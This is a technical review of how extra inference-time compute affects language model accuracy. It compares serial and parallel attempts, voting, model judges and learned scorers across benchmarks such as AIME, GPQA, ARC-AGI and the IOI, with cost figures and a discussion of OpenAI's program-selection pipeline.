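The gains are averages over the six models and both feedback conditions. They varied a lot between models, with a spread of about 11 points on FrontierMath and 10 on Humanity's Last Exam. The FrontierMath sample has only 12 problems, so each one is worth more than 8 points.

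The raw gains are hard to compare because the budgets grew by different factors, about 78 on Humanity's Last Exam and only 1.4 on TerminalBench. The last column divides each gain by log₁₀(cap / usual budget). By that measure, TerminalBench scores, which look almost flat, were rising nearly as fast as FrontierMath scores, although the TerminalBench estimate comes from a short stretch of the curve. McFadyen and colleagues also found that all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the cap. All ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens, as were three of the five on The Last Ones at 100 million. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off before 16,000 tokens.

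An attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even when the model had no feedback. The scores are therefore closer to coverage than to scores on a one-answer test. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where allowing resubmissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points, and on the other three benchmarks feedback had no statistically significant effect on success. Someone who asks a hard question without an answer key should expect a gain nearer the no-feedback figures, and has to decide which submission to believe.

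### One long attempt or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues then reanalyzed the same attempts to see what would happen if a fixed token budget were divided among one, two, five or ten of them. The scores below are averages at the full caps, so on FrontierMath one attempt gets 10 million tokens or ten attempts get a million each.

| Benchmark | pass@1 | pass@10 | Difference (points) | Total budget at which ten attempts overtake one |
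|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1% | 78.4% | +28.3 | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | +18.9 | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | +6.3 | 5M–10M |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | +2.8 | 9M–10M |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | +2.8 | 23M–30M |

Splitting the token budget across several attempts helped a lot only on the two benchmarks where the model just answers a question. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten attempts overtook one when each had about 22,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, each attempt needed at least 2.3 million, presumably because a model has to read the code, change it and run tests before it has anything worth submitting. Shorter attempts tend to run out of tokens before they get far.

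HealthBench gives partial credit, and for this comparison an answer passed if it scored above 0.38, the median. The HealthBench figure needs some care because getting above the median once in ten tries is not very demanding.

The two sides also had equal token allowances but may have used different amounts. Without feedback, 98% of attempts on Humanity's Last Exam ended because the model kept giving the same answer, and only 2% ran out of tokens. One attempt could therefore leave most of its 5 million tokens unused, while ten fresh attempts could use more of them. Some of the 18.9-point gain probably comes from using more tokens.

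Newer models tended to gain less from splitting on all five benchmarks, though six models are too few to establish a firm rule. The rank correlations that McFadyen and colleagues report imply that, of the 15 possible pairs of models, the newer model gained less in 13 on TerminalBench, 12 on FrontierMath, 11 on each of the question-and-answer benchmarks and 10 on SWE-Bench Pro. On FrontierMath, the three newest models all had a lower pass@10 than pass@1, and so did Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench. A likely reason is that newer models solve some hard problems only late in a long attempt, after using more than a tenth of the budget. Better first attempts also leave less to gain. A later section discusses this and other causes of shrinking gains.

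### Why two direct comparisons disagree

Two other studies compared serial and parallel attempts directly and reached opposite conclusions. Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, found that serial attempts won in 43 of 45 comparisons. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, found that parallel attempts were consistently better.

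Sharma and Chopra gave five open models 3, 6 or 9 attempts of up to 4,096 tokens each. In the serial version, the model received its previous reasoning with a request to continue, look for errors and check its approach. In the parallel version, it started afresh each time, and a vote among the attempts decided the answer. The largest gap was on AIME 2025, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six serial attempts and 30.0% with six parallel ones.

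Gu and colleagues tested reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-14B and smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They set no thinking budget for Gemini and gave the others a context of about 32,000 tokens. On AIME 2025, they compared voting among independent answers with generating up to eight answers in sequence, using the prompt "Please re-answer" or a request to find and fix mistakes. On 167 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, they ran tests to choose among the independently generated programs.

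The choice of models explains part of the conflict. Three of Sharma and Chopra's five were "instruct" models, which haven't been trained to think at length before answering. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, class two of them, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct, as non-thinking models, and the third is a smaller Qwen3 from the same series. With six attempts, the serial advantage on the two AIME exams averaged about 31 points for these three models and about 8 points for the other two, OpenAI's open reasoning models GPT-OSS-20B and 120B. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, it averaged only 4 points across all five.

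The cap of 4,096 tokens probably matters too. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 8,793 reasoning tokens per competition problem, so many of the parallel attempts may have stopped halfway through a solution, while a serial attempt could pick up where the last one stopped. Sharma and Chopra may therefore have compared one solution of 24,576 tokens with a vote among six unfinished ones. In a further test on GPQA Diamond, they forced the model to use its whole allowance, from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. The serial approach still scored 6.6 to 8.9 points higher, but this test again used one of the instruct models.

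Gu and colleagues' comparison favors parallel attempts because they matched the number of answers rather than the number of tokens. Models that were given their earlier answers did much less thinking about the next one. Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking on the programming problems fell below 2,000 tokens when it was given all its earlier answers. The parallel attempts therefore won partly because they used more computation. Gu and colleagues also gave their serial models only the earlier answers, sometimes with a summary of the thinking, whereas Sharma and Chopra passed on the reasoning itself.

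Gu and colleagues investigated why the serial models did poorly. Voting over the serial answers didn't close the gap, and choosing among them with a perfect judge if anything widened it. A long context didn't seem to be the problem either, since adding 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before a question left Gemini's accuracy at about 63%. The serial answers were too alike. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, Gemini's programs averaged 0.88 when written independently and 0.97 when written in series. In one series, Qwen3-14B gave the same faulty argument and wrong answer, 147, in its seventh and eighth attempts at a problem whose answer is 735.

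The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. More serial work helps a model that hasn't finished, or that never learned to think at length. Once a reasoning model has completed an attempt, starting afresh usually helps more than trying again with the old answer in view. The crossover budgets in McFadyen and colleagues' study are consistent with this explanation, but it remains an inference because neither of the two comparisons tested the other's set-up on its own models.

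### When backtracking beats starting again

Independent attempts are weak on problems with many dependent steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, it completes n steps correctly with probability p^n. At 99% per step, it has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps. For 690 steps the chance is about 0.1%, and ten attempts raise that only to about 1%.

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a deliberately simple task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then listed words and asked for the running total. When models had to answer directly, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't handle more than six words at 80% accuracy. The reasoning model R1 handled over 100, and GPT-5 handled 2,176. In a preliminary test, majority voting only slightly increased the number of words models could handle. Addition is an extreme case because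 the model has nothing to discover and only has to avoid slips, but long calculations and long programming tasks also depend partly on avoiding slips.

A chain of thought can do more than avoid slips, because the model can go back. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, worked out when this beats independent sampling. In their theory, a model makes a complete attempt, fails, and then picks out one step as the mistake. On later attempts, that step becomes less likely:

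new score = original score − η × (number of times the model has flagged the step)

The scores determine the probabilities of the possible next steps, and each flag multiplies a step's relative likelihood by e^(−η). The outcome then depends on which mistake the model flags.

Suppose a problem has 20 steps, each with two equally likely options, only one of them right. An independent attempt has a 1 in 2^20 chance of success, or about one in a million. If the model finds the earliest wrong step after each failure and never repeats that mistake, every failure settles one step for good, so the model fails at most 20 times before succeeding. But if it notices mistakes only in the second half of the attempt, it may go on refining a solution that went wrong at step one. Wolf and colleagues prove that in this case the chance of a correct first step doesn't change for the first 2^10, or 1,024, attempts.

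Their general result doesn't require perfect reflection. Leaving out logarithmic factors and a term for the desired level of certainty, the number of attempts grows at most like

n × W × (m + log(1/γ) / (q × η))

where W is the largest number of options at any step and γ is the smallest chance that the original model gives to a correct next step. The model may need to make the same mistake m times before it can recognize it, after which it finds it with probability q. The important point is that n appears as a factor, whereas for independent attempts it is an exponent. If the model finds the mistake a few steps late, the cost grows exponentially with the delay. Praise is riskier than criticism in this theory, because making a wrong step more likely always lowers the chance of success.

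The result is measured in attempts and leaves out the computation needed to reread a growing history. It also assumes that a model never resumes from a line of reasoning it has already rejected. Real models do, and Wolf and colleagues found that such loops account for many failed chains. Their tests on real models were small. A 4-billion-parameter model could often find the earliest error they had planted in arithmetic or algebra, but that is much easier than finding its own error in a competition problem.

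Still, the theory helps explain Gu and colleagues' results. The prompt "Please re-answer" gives the model no information about where its answer went wrong. They also tried showing the model the errors from every test its program failed, including tests that are normally hidden. Serial attempts then caught up with parallel ones for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 14-billion-parameter model, but not for the 7-billion-parameter one. Few users have such complete tests, but those with them have a good reason to send the errors back instead of starting again.

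### When more thinking lowers accuracy

Longer chains of thought are often less accurate, but this alone doesn't show that the extra length causes the errors. Muennighoff and colleagues repeatedly sampled s1-32B until they had answers below a given length, and found that accuracy rose as they lowered the limit. They think the short chains were mostly cases where the model was on the right track from the start, while the long ones contained mistakes and backtracking. If so, cutting off a long chain wouldn't make it correct.

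Experiments that change the length of a chain are better evidence. When Muennighoff and colleagues twice kept s1-32B from ending its reasoning but added no text, its accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.2% on 500 problems from MATH and from 57.6% to 55.1% on GPQA Diamond. When they added "Wait", accuracy stayed at 93.0% on the MATH problems and rose to 59.6% on GPQA Diamond. Extra tokens therefore lowered accuracy slightly unless something prompted the model to check its work. In another test, they asked for up to 512 steps, and the response overran the context window on 12 of the 30 AIME problems, which lowered accuracy sharply.

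A model can also abandon a good answer. When McFadyen and colleagues had models make several attempts without feedback, counting only the first or the last submission lowered the success rate on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then moved to a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models that found a correct solution kept it. Gu and colleagues found that Qwen3 models became less accurate on AIME when repeatedly asked to find problems with their answers. Wolf and colleagues measured a small reasoning model's chance of success before and after its self-corrections. Most corrections changed little, a few helped a great deal, and some made success less likely.

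The length at which thinking becomes harmful depends on the model and the task, so it is worth running the same questions at two or three effort settings before paying for the highest.

### One budget for several questions

Users often have many questions and one token budget, and might hope that a reasoning model would spend the right amount on each question. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* with mock exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems. The model received all the problems and their point values at once, with a single limit on reasoning tokens for the whole exam. It could work on the problems in any order and skip any of them. They tested seven models, of which DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro were the strongest.

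The models mostly worked through the problems in order, and on longer exams they spent a larger share of the budget on the early ones. On 20-problem exams, the five smaller models did substantial work on 40% of the problems on average, and V4 Flash on only 23%. Point values made almost no difference. When the hardest problems came first and were worth the least, the two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 points lower than when the easy, valuable ones came first.

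On one set of ten-problem exams, an average of 32% of the reasoning tokens also went to problems that the same model had failed when it could spend up to 40,960 tokens on each. A model can't know in advance which problems it will fail, but a good test-taker would give up on them sooner. Telling the models to plan their time raised the share of problems that the smaller models worked on from 40% to 54% on the longest exams, but it didn't make them favor the valuable problems.

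Fan and colleagues compared the models' own allocation with giving each question its own prompt and an equal share of the tokens. With 5 problems, the models' allocation scored 2.6 points higher on average, and with 10 there was almost no difference. With 20, the equal split was better for all seven models, by 5 points on average. Part of that advantage may come from the separate prompts, which keep the problems from interfering with each other. A user with a long list of questions gets both benefits by sending them one at a time, each with its own cap.

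## Sampling many answers and choosing one

When a model has made several attempts and no program can check them, the answer to submit is usually chosen by a vote, a learned scorer or a model acting as judge.

### Three ways to choose

All three rules start with a script that collects k independent responses to the same question.

For a majority vote, the script extracts the final answer from each response, converts equivalent answers such as 1/2 and 0.5 to one form, and counts them without using extra tokens. Ties usually go to the earliest answer, in which case a vote between two attempts can't improve on the first, since they either agree or tie.

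A learned scorer is a reward model that rates each candidate separately. In best-of-n, the script submits the candidate with the highest score. Unlike a vote, a scorer can pick a correct answer that appears only once. But each extra sample also adds a chance that a wrong answer will outscore the correct ones. Suppose the model solves a problem 30% of the time, and 1% of its wrong solutions score higher than any correct one. With 10 samples, the scorer picks a correct answer about 91% of the time. With 100 samples this falls to 50%, and with 1,000 it is almost zero, because the pool nearly always contains at least one of those high-scoring wrong solutions.

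A model judge, often the same model that wrote the answers, reads all the candidates together and picks one. It can compare their arguments, but it may have the same weaknesses that caused the errors. A reasoning model also writes a long chain of thought before choosing, so judging can use as much compute as another attempt.

### Coverage and the choice

The value of any of these rules depends on two quantities:

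final accuracy = coverage × chance of choosing a correct candidate when there is one

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, call the second factor "conversion". The equation is exact as long as the system submits one of its candidates, because the system then can't be right when all of them are wrong. Choosing at random gives the same average accuracy as a single attempt, so a selection rule has to do better than chance for the extra samples to improve accuracy.

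A model might answer a question correctly with probability 0.3, give one particular wrong answer with probability 0.5, and give other wrong answers that never repeat with the remaining probability of 0.2.

| Samples | Coverage | Chance that the vote picks a correct candidate when there is one | Final accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 44% | 29% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 18% | 18% |
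| 64 | over 99.9% | 3% | 3% |

As the number of samples grows, coverage quickly approaches 1, but the vote becomes less accurate because the wrong answer is more likely to outnumber the correct one. At 16 samples, any rule that picks a correct candidate more than about 30% of the time would beat a single attempt, but the vote picks one only 18% of the time.

Voting has the opposite effect when the wrong answers are scattered. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.3 and no wrong answer exceeds 0.1, a vote over many samples is almost always right. With many samples, the benchmark score therefore approaches the share of questions whose most common answer is correct. The average can stay flat if voting corrects the answers to some questions but makes others wrong.

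### o1 with 64 and 1,000 samples

OpenAI reported that o1 scored 11.1 out of 15 (74%) on the 2024 AIME exams with one sample per problem, and 12.5 (83%) with a vote among 64 samples. The score rose to 13.9 when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 samples.

Both steps add 1.4 problems, but the second changes the selection rule as well as the number of samples. OpenAI published neither the result of a vote among 1,000 samples nor the scorer's result on 64, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from each change. On most problems, the winning answer is already stable in a vote among 64, which suggests that a vote among 1,000 would have added little and that the scorer mattered. The scorer may also have depended on the larger pool. If o1 solves a problem only 1% of the time, 64 samples contain a correct answer about 47% of the time, and 1,000 samples almost always do. The result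 implies that at least 93% of the problems had a correct answer among their 1,000 samples, and that the scorer rarely chose a wrong solution over a correct one.

On GPQA Diamond, the multiple-choice science test, voting among 64 samples barely improved o1's accuracy over a single sample. The table gives both accuracies.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% → 13.4% | 44.6% → 56.7% | 74.4% → 83.3% |
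| GPQA Diamond | 50.6% → 56.1% | 73.3% → 78.3% | 77.3% → 78.0% |
| Physics questions | 59.5% → 68.6% | 89.4% → 89.5% | 92.8% → 94.2% |
| Chemistry questions | 40.2% → 43.0% | 59.9% → 60.2% | 64.7% → 65.6% |
| Biology questions | 61.6% → 63.2% | 65.9% → 73.7% | 69.2% → 68.4% |

o1's overall gain of 0.7 points is between one and two of the 198 questions. In biology the vote lowered its score, but there are only 19 biology questions. The vote got 13 of them right, compared with an average of 13.1 for single attempts, so the drop is too small to mean much.

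The 5-point gain for o1-preview looks like a mistake in OpenAI's table. GPQA Diamond has 86 physics, 93 chemistry and 19 biology questions. Weighted by those counts, o1-preview's voting scores in the three subjects average 74.2%, but the table lists 78.3% overall. The same calculation reproduces every other overall GPQA figure in the table to within 0.3 points. If the subject scores are right, voting added about one point for each of the o1 models and 5.5 for GPT-4o.

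Answer format probably explains part of the difference between the two benchmarks. A slip in an AIME calculation can produce almost any number up to 999, so wrong answers rarely get many votes, whereas a GPQA question has only three wrong options. GPT-4o's largest GPQA gain was in physics, where many questions require calculation, and o1 already solved 93% of the physics questions in one attempt. When a model gets a question wrong because it doesn't know a fact, it may well give the same wrong answer every time.

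### Medical exam questions

Voting was also part of Medprompt, a prompting method that Microsoft researchers had developed for GPT-4. For each medical question, Medprompt finds similar questions and shows them to the model as examples, with reasoning that GPT-4 wrote for them. The model then answers several times, with the options in a different order each time, and Medprompt picks the most common answer. A model may slightly favor the first option, for example, and if the order never changed, every sample would share that bias and the vote couldn't remove it.

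Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), in *From Medprompt to o1*, examined how much of this still helped o1-preview. On the 1,273 questions of MedQA, which are modelled on the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt had scored 90.2%, while o1-preview scored 96.0% when given only the question. GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt still did better on one of the other benchmarks, a set of clinical-knowledge questions, scoring 95.8% to o1-preview's 93.6%.

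They then tested parts of Medprompt separately on o1-preview, running each evaluation three times. Showing the model five example questions with answers (few-shot prompting) clearly lowered its MedQA accuracy. Across all the benchmarks, examples had an inconsistent effect that was negative on average. A prompt written for the type of exam helped slightly. Voting with shuffled answer options (ensembling) raised accuracy on every benchmark.

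Voting among several answers also raised the cost. Running all of MedQA cost about $5 with GPT-4o and a few examples, for roughly 88% accuracy; $50 with GPT-4o and Medprompt, for roughly 92%; and $500 with a vote among five o1-preview answers, for roughly 96%. Each step added about four points and multiplied the cost by about ten. The three methods cost 0.4, 4 and 39 cents per question.

Most of the last four points came from changing the model. A single plain attempt by o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA, so voting could have added little. There may have been little left to gain, since some MedQA questions have wrong labels or missing information. On a Japanese licensing exam from February 2024, o1-preview missed 5 of 275 questions before voting. Voting helped there too, but it could have fixed at most those five.

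### ARC Prize's tests of o1 and o3

o1 had far more room to improve on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of ARC Prize's puzzle benchmark. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports ARC Prize's first test of o1, in which o1-preview scored 18%, o1-mini 9.5% and GPT-4o 5% on a set of tasks that the organization keeps private.

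ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) gives scores for the full o1 at three effort settings. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the o3-preview results. ARC Prize has since recalculated the o3-preview costs using the price of o3-pro, a later product.

| System | Score | Tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, low effort | 20.5% | 7,000 | $0.43 |
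| o1, medium effort | 31% | 13,000 | $0.79 |
| o1, high effort | 35% | 22,000 | $1.31 |
| o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | 335,000 | $26 |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | 57 million | $4,560 |

o3-preview used about 56,000 tokens per sample at both settings. The extra compute therefore seems to have gone entirely into more samples of about the same length, which makes this a fairly clean test of parallel sampling on a reasoning model. Going from 6 samples to 1,024 halved the number of unsolved tasks. It added 11.8 points, or about 5 for each tenfold increase in compute, compared with about 29 per tenfold for o1 between low and high effort. The two rates come from different models, and o3-preview had less room to improve. The larger run still cost about $38,000 for each additional task solved, when ARC Prize could pay a person roughly $5 to do one.

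ARC Prize didn't report how OpenAI's system reduced 1,024 answers to a submission, so the result isn't evidence that any particular selection rule worked. It suggested that o3 might search over chains of thought with the help of an evaluator model, but described this as speculation. Samples of equal length would also be consistent with choosing the answer by a simple vote.

The jump from o1's 35% to o3-preview's 75.7% is much harder to interpret than the step from 6 samples to 1,024, because o3-preview was a newer model with longer chains of thought, it had six samples per task, and OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model with less test-time compute. It scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). At high effort it returned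 answers to only 37 of 100 tasks. It got 82% of those right, but the tasks it finished first tended to be easier, so ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard.

Sampling helped models without reasoning training much more when a program could check the candidates. ARC Prize reported that Ryan Greenblatt reached 43% by having GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each puzzle and testing them on the example grids. Jeremy Berman raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 14% to 53.6% by generating up to 500 programs per puzzle and building new ones from the best, according to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Both scores exceed the 35% o1 reached at high effort. Ordinary models with external search fell far short of o1 on AIME, where they had no comparable check.

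Current models have moved well past this benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later version.

### Votes and judges on 2026 models

Yang and colleagues published a broader test of selection rules in October 2026. Their benchmark, SELF-POT, includes 100 programming and 60 mathematics problems. They ran five relatively cheap reasoning models: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3-Next-80B, GLM-5, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax M2.5. In the main parallel method, a model wrote three candidate answers and then judged them, with the same token allowance for judging as for one attempt. Yang and colleagues later applied other selection rules to the same saved candidates, so no rule had the advantage of a luckier set.

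For programming, five models and 100 problems make 500 cases.

| Selection rule | Correct out of 500 | Change from one attempt (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 419 | – |
| Model judge | 376 | −8.6 |
| Model judge, or the first non-empty candidate if judging fails | 437 | +3.6 |
| Most public example tests passed | 453 | +6.8 |
| Coverage (at least one correct candidate) | 457 | +7.6 |

With the judge, three attempts did worse than one. At least one attempt was correct on 91.4% of problems, but the system submitted a correct program in only 82% of those cases, for a final accuracy of 75.2%. In 64 of the 81 cases where it had a correct candidate but didn't submit one, the system never produced a valid choice and submitted nothing. Submitting the first non-empty candidate in such cases recovered 61 correct answers without further model calls. A reported drop in accuracy from sampling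 may therefore be due to a flaw in the script.

Choosing by the example tests that came with each problem did even better and, because it needed no judge, cost 12–49% less. In the 98 cases with both correct and incorrect candidates, the tests led to a correct submission 94 times, compared with 78 for the judge with a fallback. When the tests were used, generating three candidates instead of two added only five correct submissions.

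The mathematics problems had no example tests, so the final answer was chosen by either a judge or a vote. Of 292 complete sets of three answers, 209 contained a correct one. Using the judge with a fallback produced 186 correct answers, and voting produced 182. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to +4.1 points, so the judge may have had no real advantage. Voting also cost 12–21% less. The original method with a judge scored an average of 4.0 points higher than a single attempt across the five models. Flash improved from 46 to 52 correct out of 60 problems, but Qwen3-Next fell from 31 to 30, although its candidates included a correct answer for 38 problems.

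The judge had looked much better in a small pilot. On 16 development problems, one attempt solved 10, a vote among three solved 9, and at least one of three attempts was correct on 13. Seven of the problems were contested, and five of those had a correct candidate. The judge picked a correct candidate on four of those five, and the vote did so on one. Yang and colleagues chose a judge for their main method partly because of this result, but most of the judge's advantage disappeared on the larger test. Anyone who chooses a selection rule by testing on a dozen or so of their own questions could easily be misled in the same way.

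They also compared the cheaper models with Claude Opus 5.5, which answered each question once. In mathematics, Opus solved 57 of 60 problems at 10.3 cents each. Flash with three attempts and a judge solved 52 at 17.6 cents each, or 8.8 cents at half price, roughly DeepSeek's off-peak rate. In programming, Flash solved 99 of 100 problems with a single attempt at 1.3 cents each, and none of the other four cheap models matched that with any selection rule. Testing a different model is worthwhile before paying for more samples from the current one.

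Repeated attempts are harder to use when a model acts on an outside system, because it can't, for example, send an email three times and keep the best result. Yang and colleagues had the models write several plans for each of 160 tasks involving everyday apps, choose one and carry it out. Accuracy fell by 4.2 points on average with two plans and by 4.6 with four. Much of the drop again came from runs that broke down early. MiniMax M2.5 failed at the planning or choosing stage on 159 tasks, so its score is weak evidence about whether comparing plans helps. Flash, the strongest of the five models on these tasks, solved 78 with no plan comparison, 82 with two plans and 81 with four.

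### Parallel attempts inside the product

OpenAI's pro modes may also run several attempts before each reply. The first, o1 pro mode, was released in December 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* describes it as a version of o1 that "uses more compute to think harder", but doesn't explain how.

OpenAI promoted o1 pro mode mainly for reliability, and counted a question as solved only if the model got it right in four out of four attempts. A model that is right 70% of the time on a question has only a 24% chance (0.7^4) of passing. If the service took a vote among nine samples before returning each response, and all the wrong samples agreed, each response would be right 90% of the time and the pass rate would rise to 66%. A longer chain of thought that raised accuracy from 70% to 90% would have the same effect, so the reliability results can't show which method OpenAI used.

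The o1 pro mode seems to have helped on ARC-AGI. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) reproduces a list by Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, that gives scores of about 50% for o1 pro and 32% for o1 at high effort. ARC Prize later published a slightly higher score of 35% for o1 at high effort.

o3-pro followed with a similar description. OpenAI's *o3-pro* calls it a version of o3 with more compute and lists a price of $80 per million output tokens. In OpenAI's tests it scored 93% on AIME 2024 and 85% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 90% and 81% for o3, according to *OpenAI debuts o3-pro, an updated reasoning model*. The AIME gain is about one problem in 30. OpenAI also ran o3 at medium effort for this comparison, so a higher effort setting might have closed some of the gap.

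Parallel attempts became more explicit with GPT-5 in August 2025. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches GPT-5* describes GPT-5 Pro as having "extended reasoning and parallel compute at test time", while OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* mentions only the extended reasoning. On 16 October 2026, OpenAI began to offer some subscribers a GPT-6 Pro feature that sends one request to several agents in parallel. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Begins Rolling Out Parallel Agents to Eligible ChatGPT Pro Users* (2026) reports that these subscribers can inspect the agents' results when the work is finished. A user who then chooses one result is making the selection themselves.

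Hidden selection can make a user's own search less likely to succeed. In the earlier example, each sample has a 30% chance of giving the correct answer and a 50% chance of giving a particular wrong one. Suppose a service votes among 16 samples before each reply, and a user requests five replies and has a good way to check them. The 80 samples almost certainly include the correct answer, but each reply is correct only 18% of the time, so the user has a 63% chance of seeing it. Five ordinary samples would have given an 83% chance with a sixteenth of the compute. Someone with a reliable test should therefore compare a pro mode with plain samples before paying for it.

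## Choosing programs by running them: OpenAI's olympiad system

A script that chooses among programs can run them and compare their behavior, which gives it more information than a vote or a judge has with ordinary text. OpenAI used this method in 2024 when it entered o1-ioi, a version of o1, in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a leading programming contest for high-school students. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI describes the selection system in detail and argues that further training made such a system unnecessary for o3.

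Contestants at the IOI get six problems worth 100 points each. Each problem has several subtasks with different input limits, so a slow program may pass a subtask with small inputs. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their score on each subtask is the best that any of these programs achieved. An olympiad score therefore reflects the best of many tries, unlike pass@1.

### From 10,000 programs to 50

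OpenAI trained o1 further with reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. The resulting model was better at writing C++ and at running and revising its programs before answering. The rest of the system worked outside the model.

The script treated every subtask as a separate problem. For each one, it gave the model the problem statement without the information about the other subtasks, and sampled 10,000 programs.

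To tell these programs apart, OpenAI needed more tests than the few public examples that come with each problem. It had the model write random input generators, and validators that check whether an input obeys the subtask's rules. OpenAI kept an input if at least 75% of the validators accepted it, and collected 256 inputs per subtask. Because the correct outputs were unknown, running the programs on these inputs could reveal a crash or a disagreement between two programs, but not which of the two was right.

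Next, the script ran the programs on all 256 inputs and clustered together programs with identical outputs. If programs A and B both return 7, 12 and 0 on three inputs and program C returns 7, 12 and 1, then A and B share a cluster and C goes into another. Correct programs end up in the same cluster even if their code is very different, as long as each input has only one right output.

The script then scored each program using a learned scoring function, with penalties for errors on the generated inputs and for failing the public tests. The score of a cluster was

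average score of its programs − penalty × number of submissions already made from it

Programs that produce the same outputs on 256 inputs probably have the same mistakes, so after a failed submission the penalty made the script more likely to choose a program that behaved differently. OpenAI tuned the weights by simulating the submission process on problems from earlier olympiads.

Finally, the script submitted up to 50 programs per problem, rotating through the subtasks from hardest to easiest. Each time, it submitted the best program from the best cluster, and it stopped working on a subtask once a program had earned full marks there. That program was known to be correct on the subtask's inputs, so if a harder subtask included all of those inputs, the script could discard any candidate for it that gave different outputs on them.

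### What selection was worth

o1-ioi took part in the 2024 olympiad under the contestants' limits of ten hours and 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 random programs per problem from the same pool would have earned 156 points on average, so selection added 57 points. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem and dropped the selection step, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

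Selection therefore recovered

(213 − 156) / (362.14 − 156) = 57 / 206.14 ≈ 28%

of the distance between random choice and the relaxed limit. The model had written enough good programs for a gold medal, but the script failed to find most of them in 50 tries.

The true share may be lower. OpenAI's paper gives the pool as 10,000 programs per subtask in one place and 10,000 per problem in another. If it was 10,000 per subtask, the 10,000 submissions per problem didn't include every program in the pool, and submitting them all might have scored more than 362.14.

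### The Codeforces ladder

OpenAI also ran o1-ioi through its simulated Codeforces contests, again with ten submissions per problem, and added the parts of the system one at a time.

| System | Rating | Percentile | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 | 89th | – |
| o1-ioi, after extra training | 1,807 | 93rd | +134 |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2,092 | 96th | +285 |
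| o1-ioi with the full selection strategy | 2,214 | 98th | +122 |

The first gain, 134 points, comes from extra training on programming problems. The second, 285 points, comes from the simplest use of test runs, which is checking programs against the public tests. The third, 122 points, comes from the generated inputs, clusters and learned scorer together. Under the rating formula, a 134-point lead means finishing ahead about 68% of the time, and a 285-point lead about 84%. Selection as a whole added 407 points, three times as much as the extra training, and the public tests alone account for 70% of that. Yang and colleagues' later experiments, in which example tests chose better than a model judge, are consistent with this.

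The filter's gain probably comes partly from drawing more samples, since the script has to start with more than ten programs to discard the failing ones and still submit ten. OpenAI doesn't say how many it drew for these tests.

TheAI's large gain from the filter is also a little surprising because, according to OpenAI, o1 could already run its code on the public tests while reasoning. If o1-ioi had always done this and fixed the failures it found, the filter would have had little to remove. The model may have skipped the check, or it may have found a failure, been unable to fix it, and submitted the program anyway. In either case, training had not yet made this basic external check redundant.

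### Did o3's training replace the pipeline?

An early version of o3 reached a Codeforces rating of 2,724, in the 99.8th percentile. A later version, tested after the event on the 2024 olympiad problems, scored 395.64 with 50 submissions per problem. That was 183 points more than o1-ioi scored under the same limit, and also more than it scored with 10,000 submissions. o3 worked from the original problem statements, without separate subtask prompts, clustering or generated test inputs. OpenAI concluded that the techniques o3 learned in training "eliminated the need" for the hand-built pipeline.

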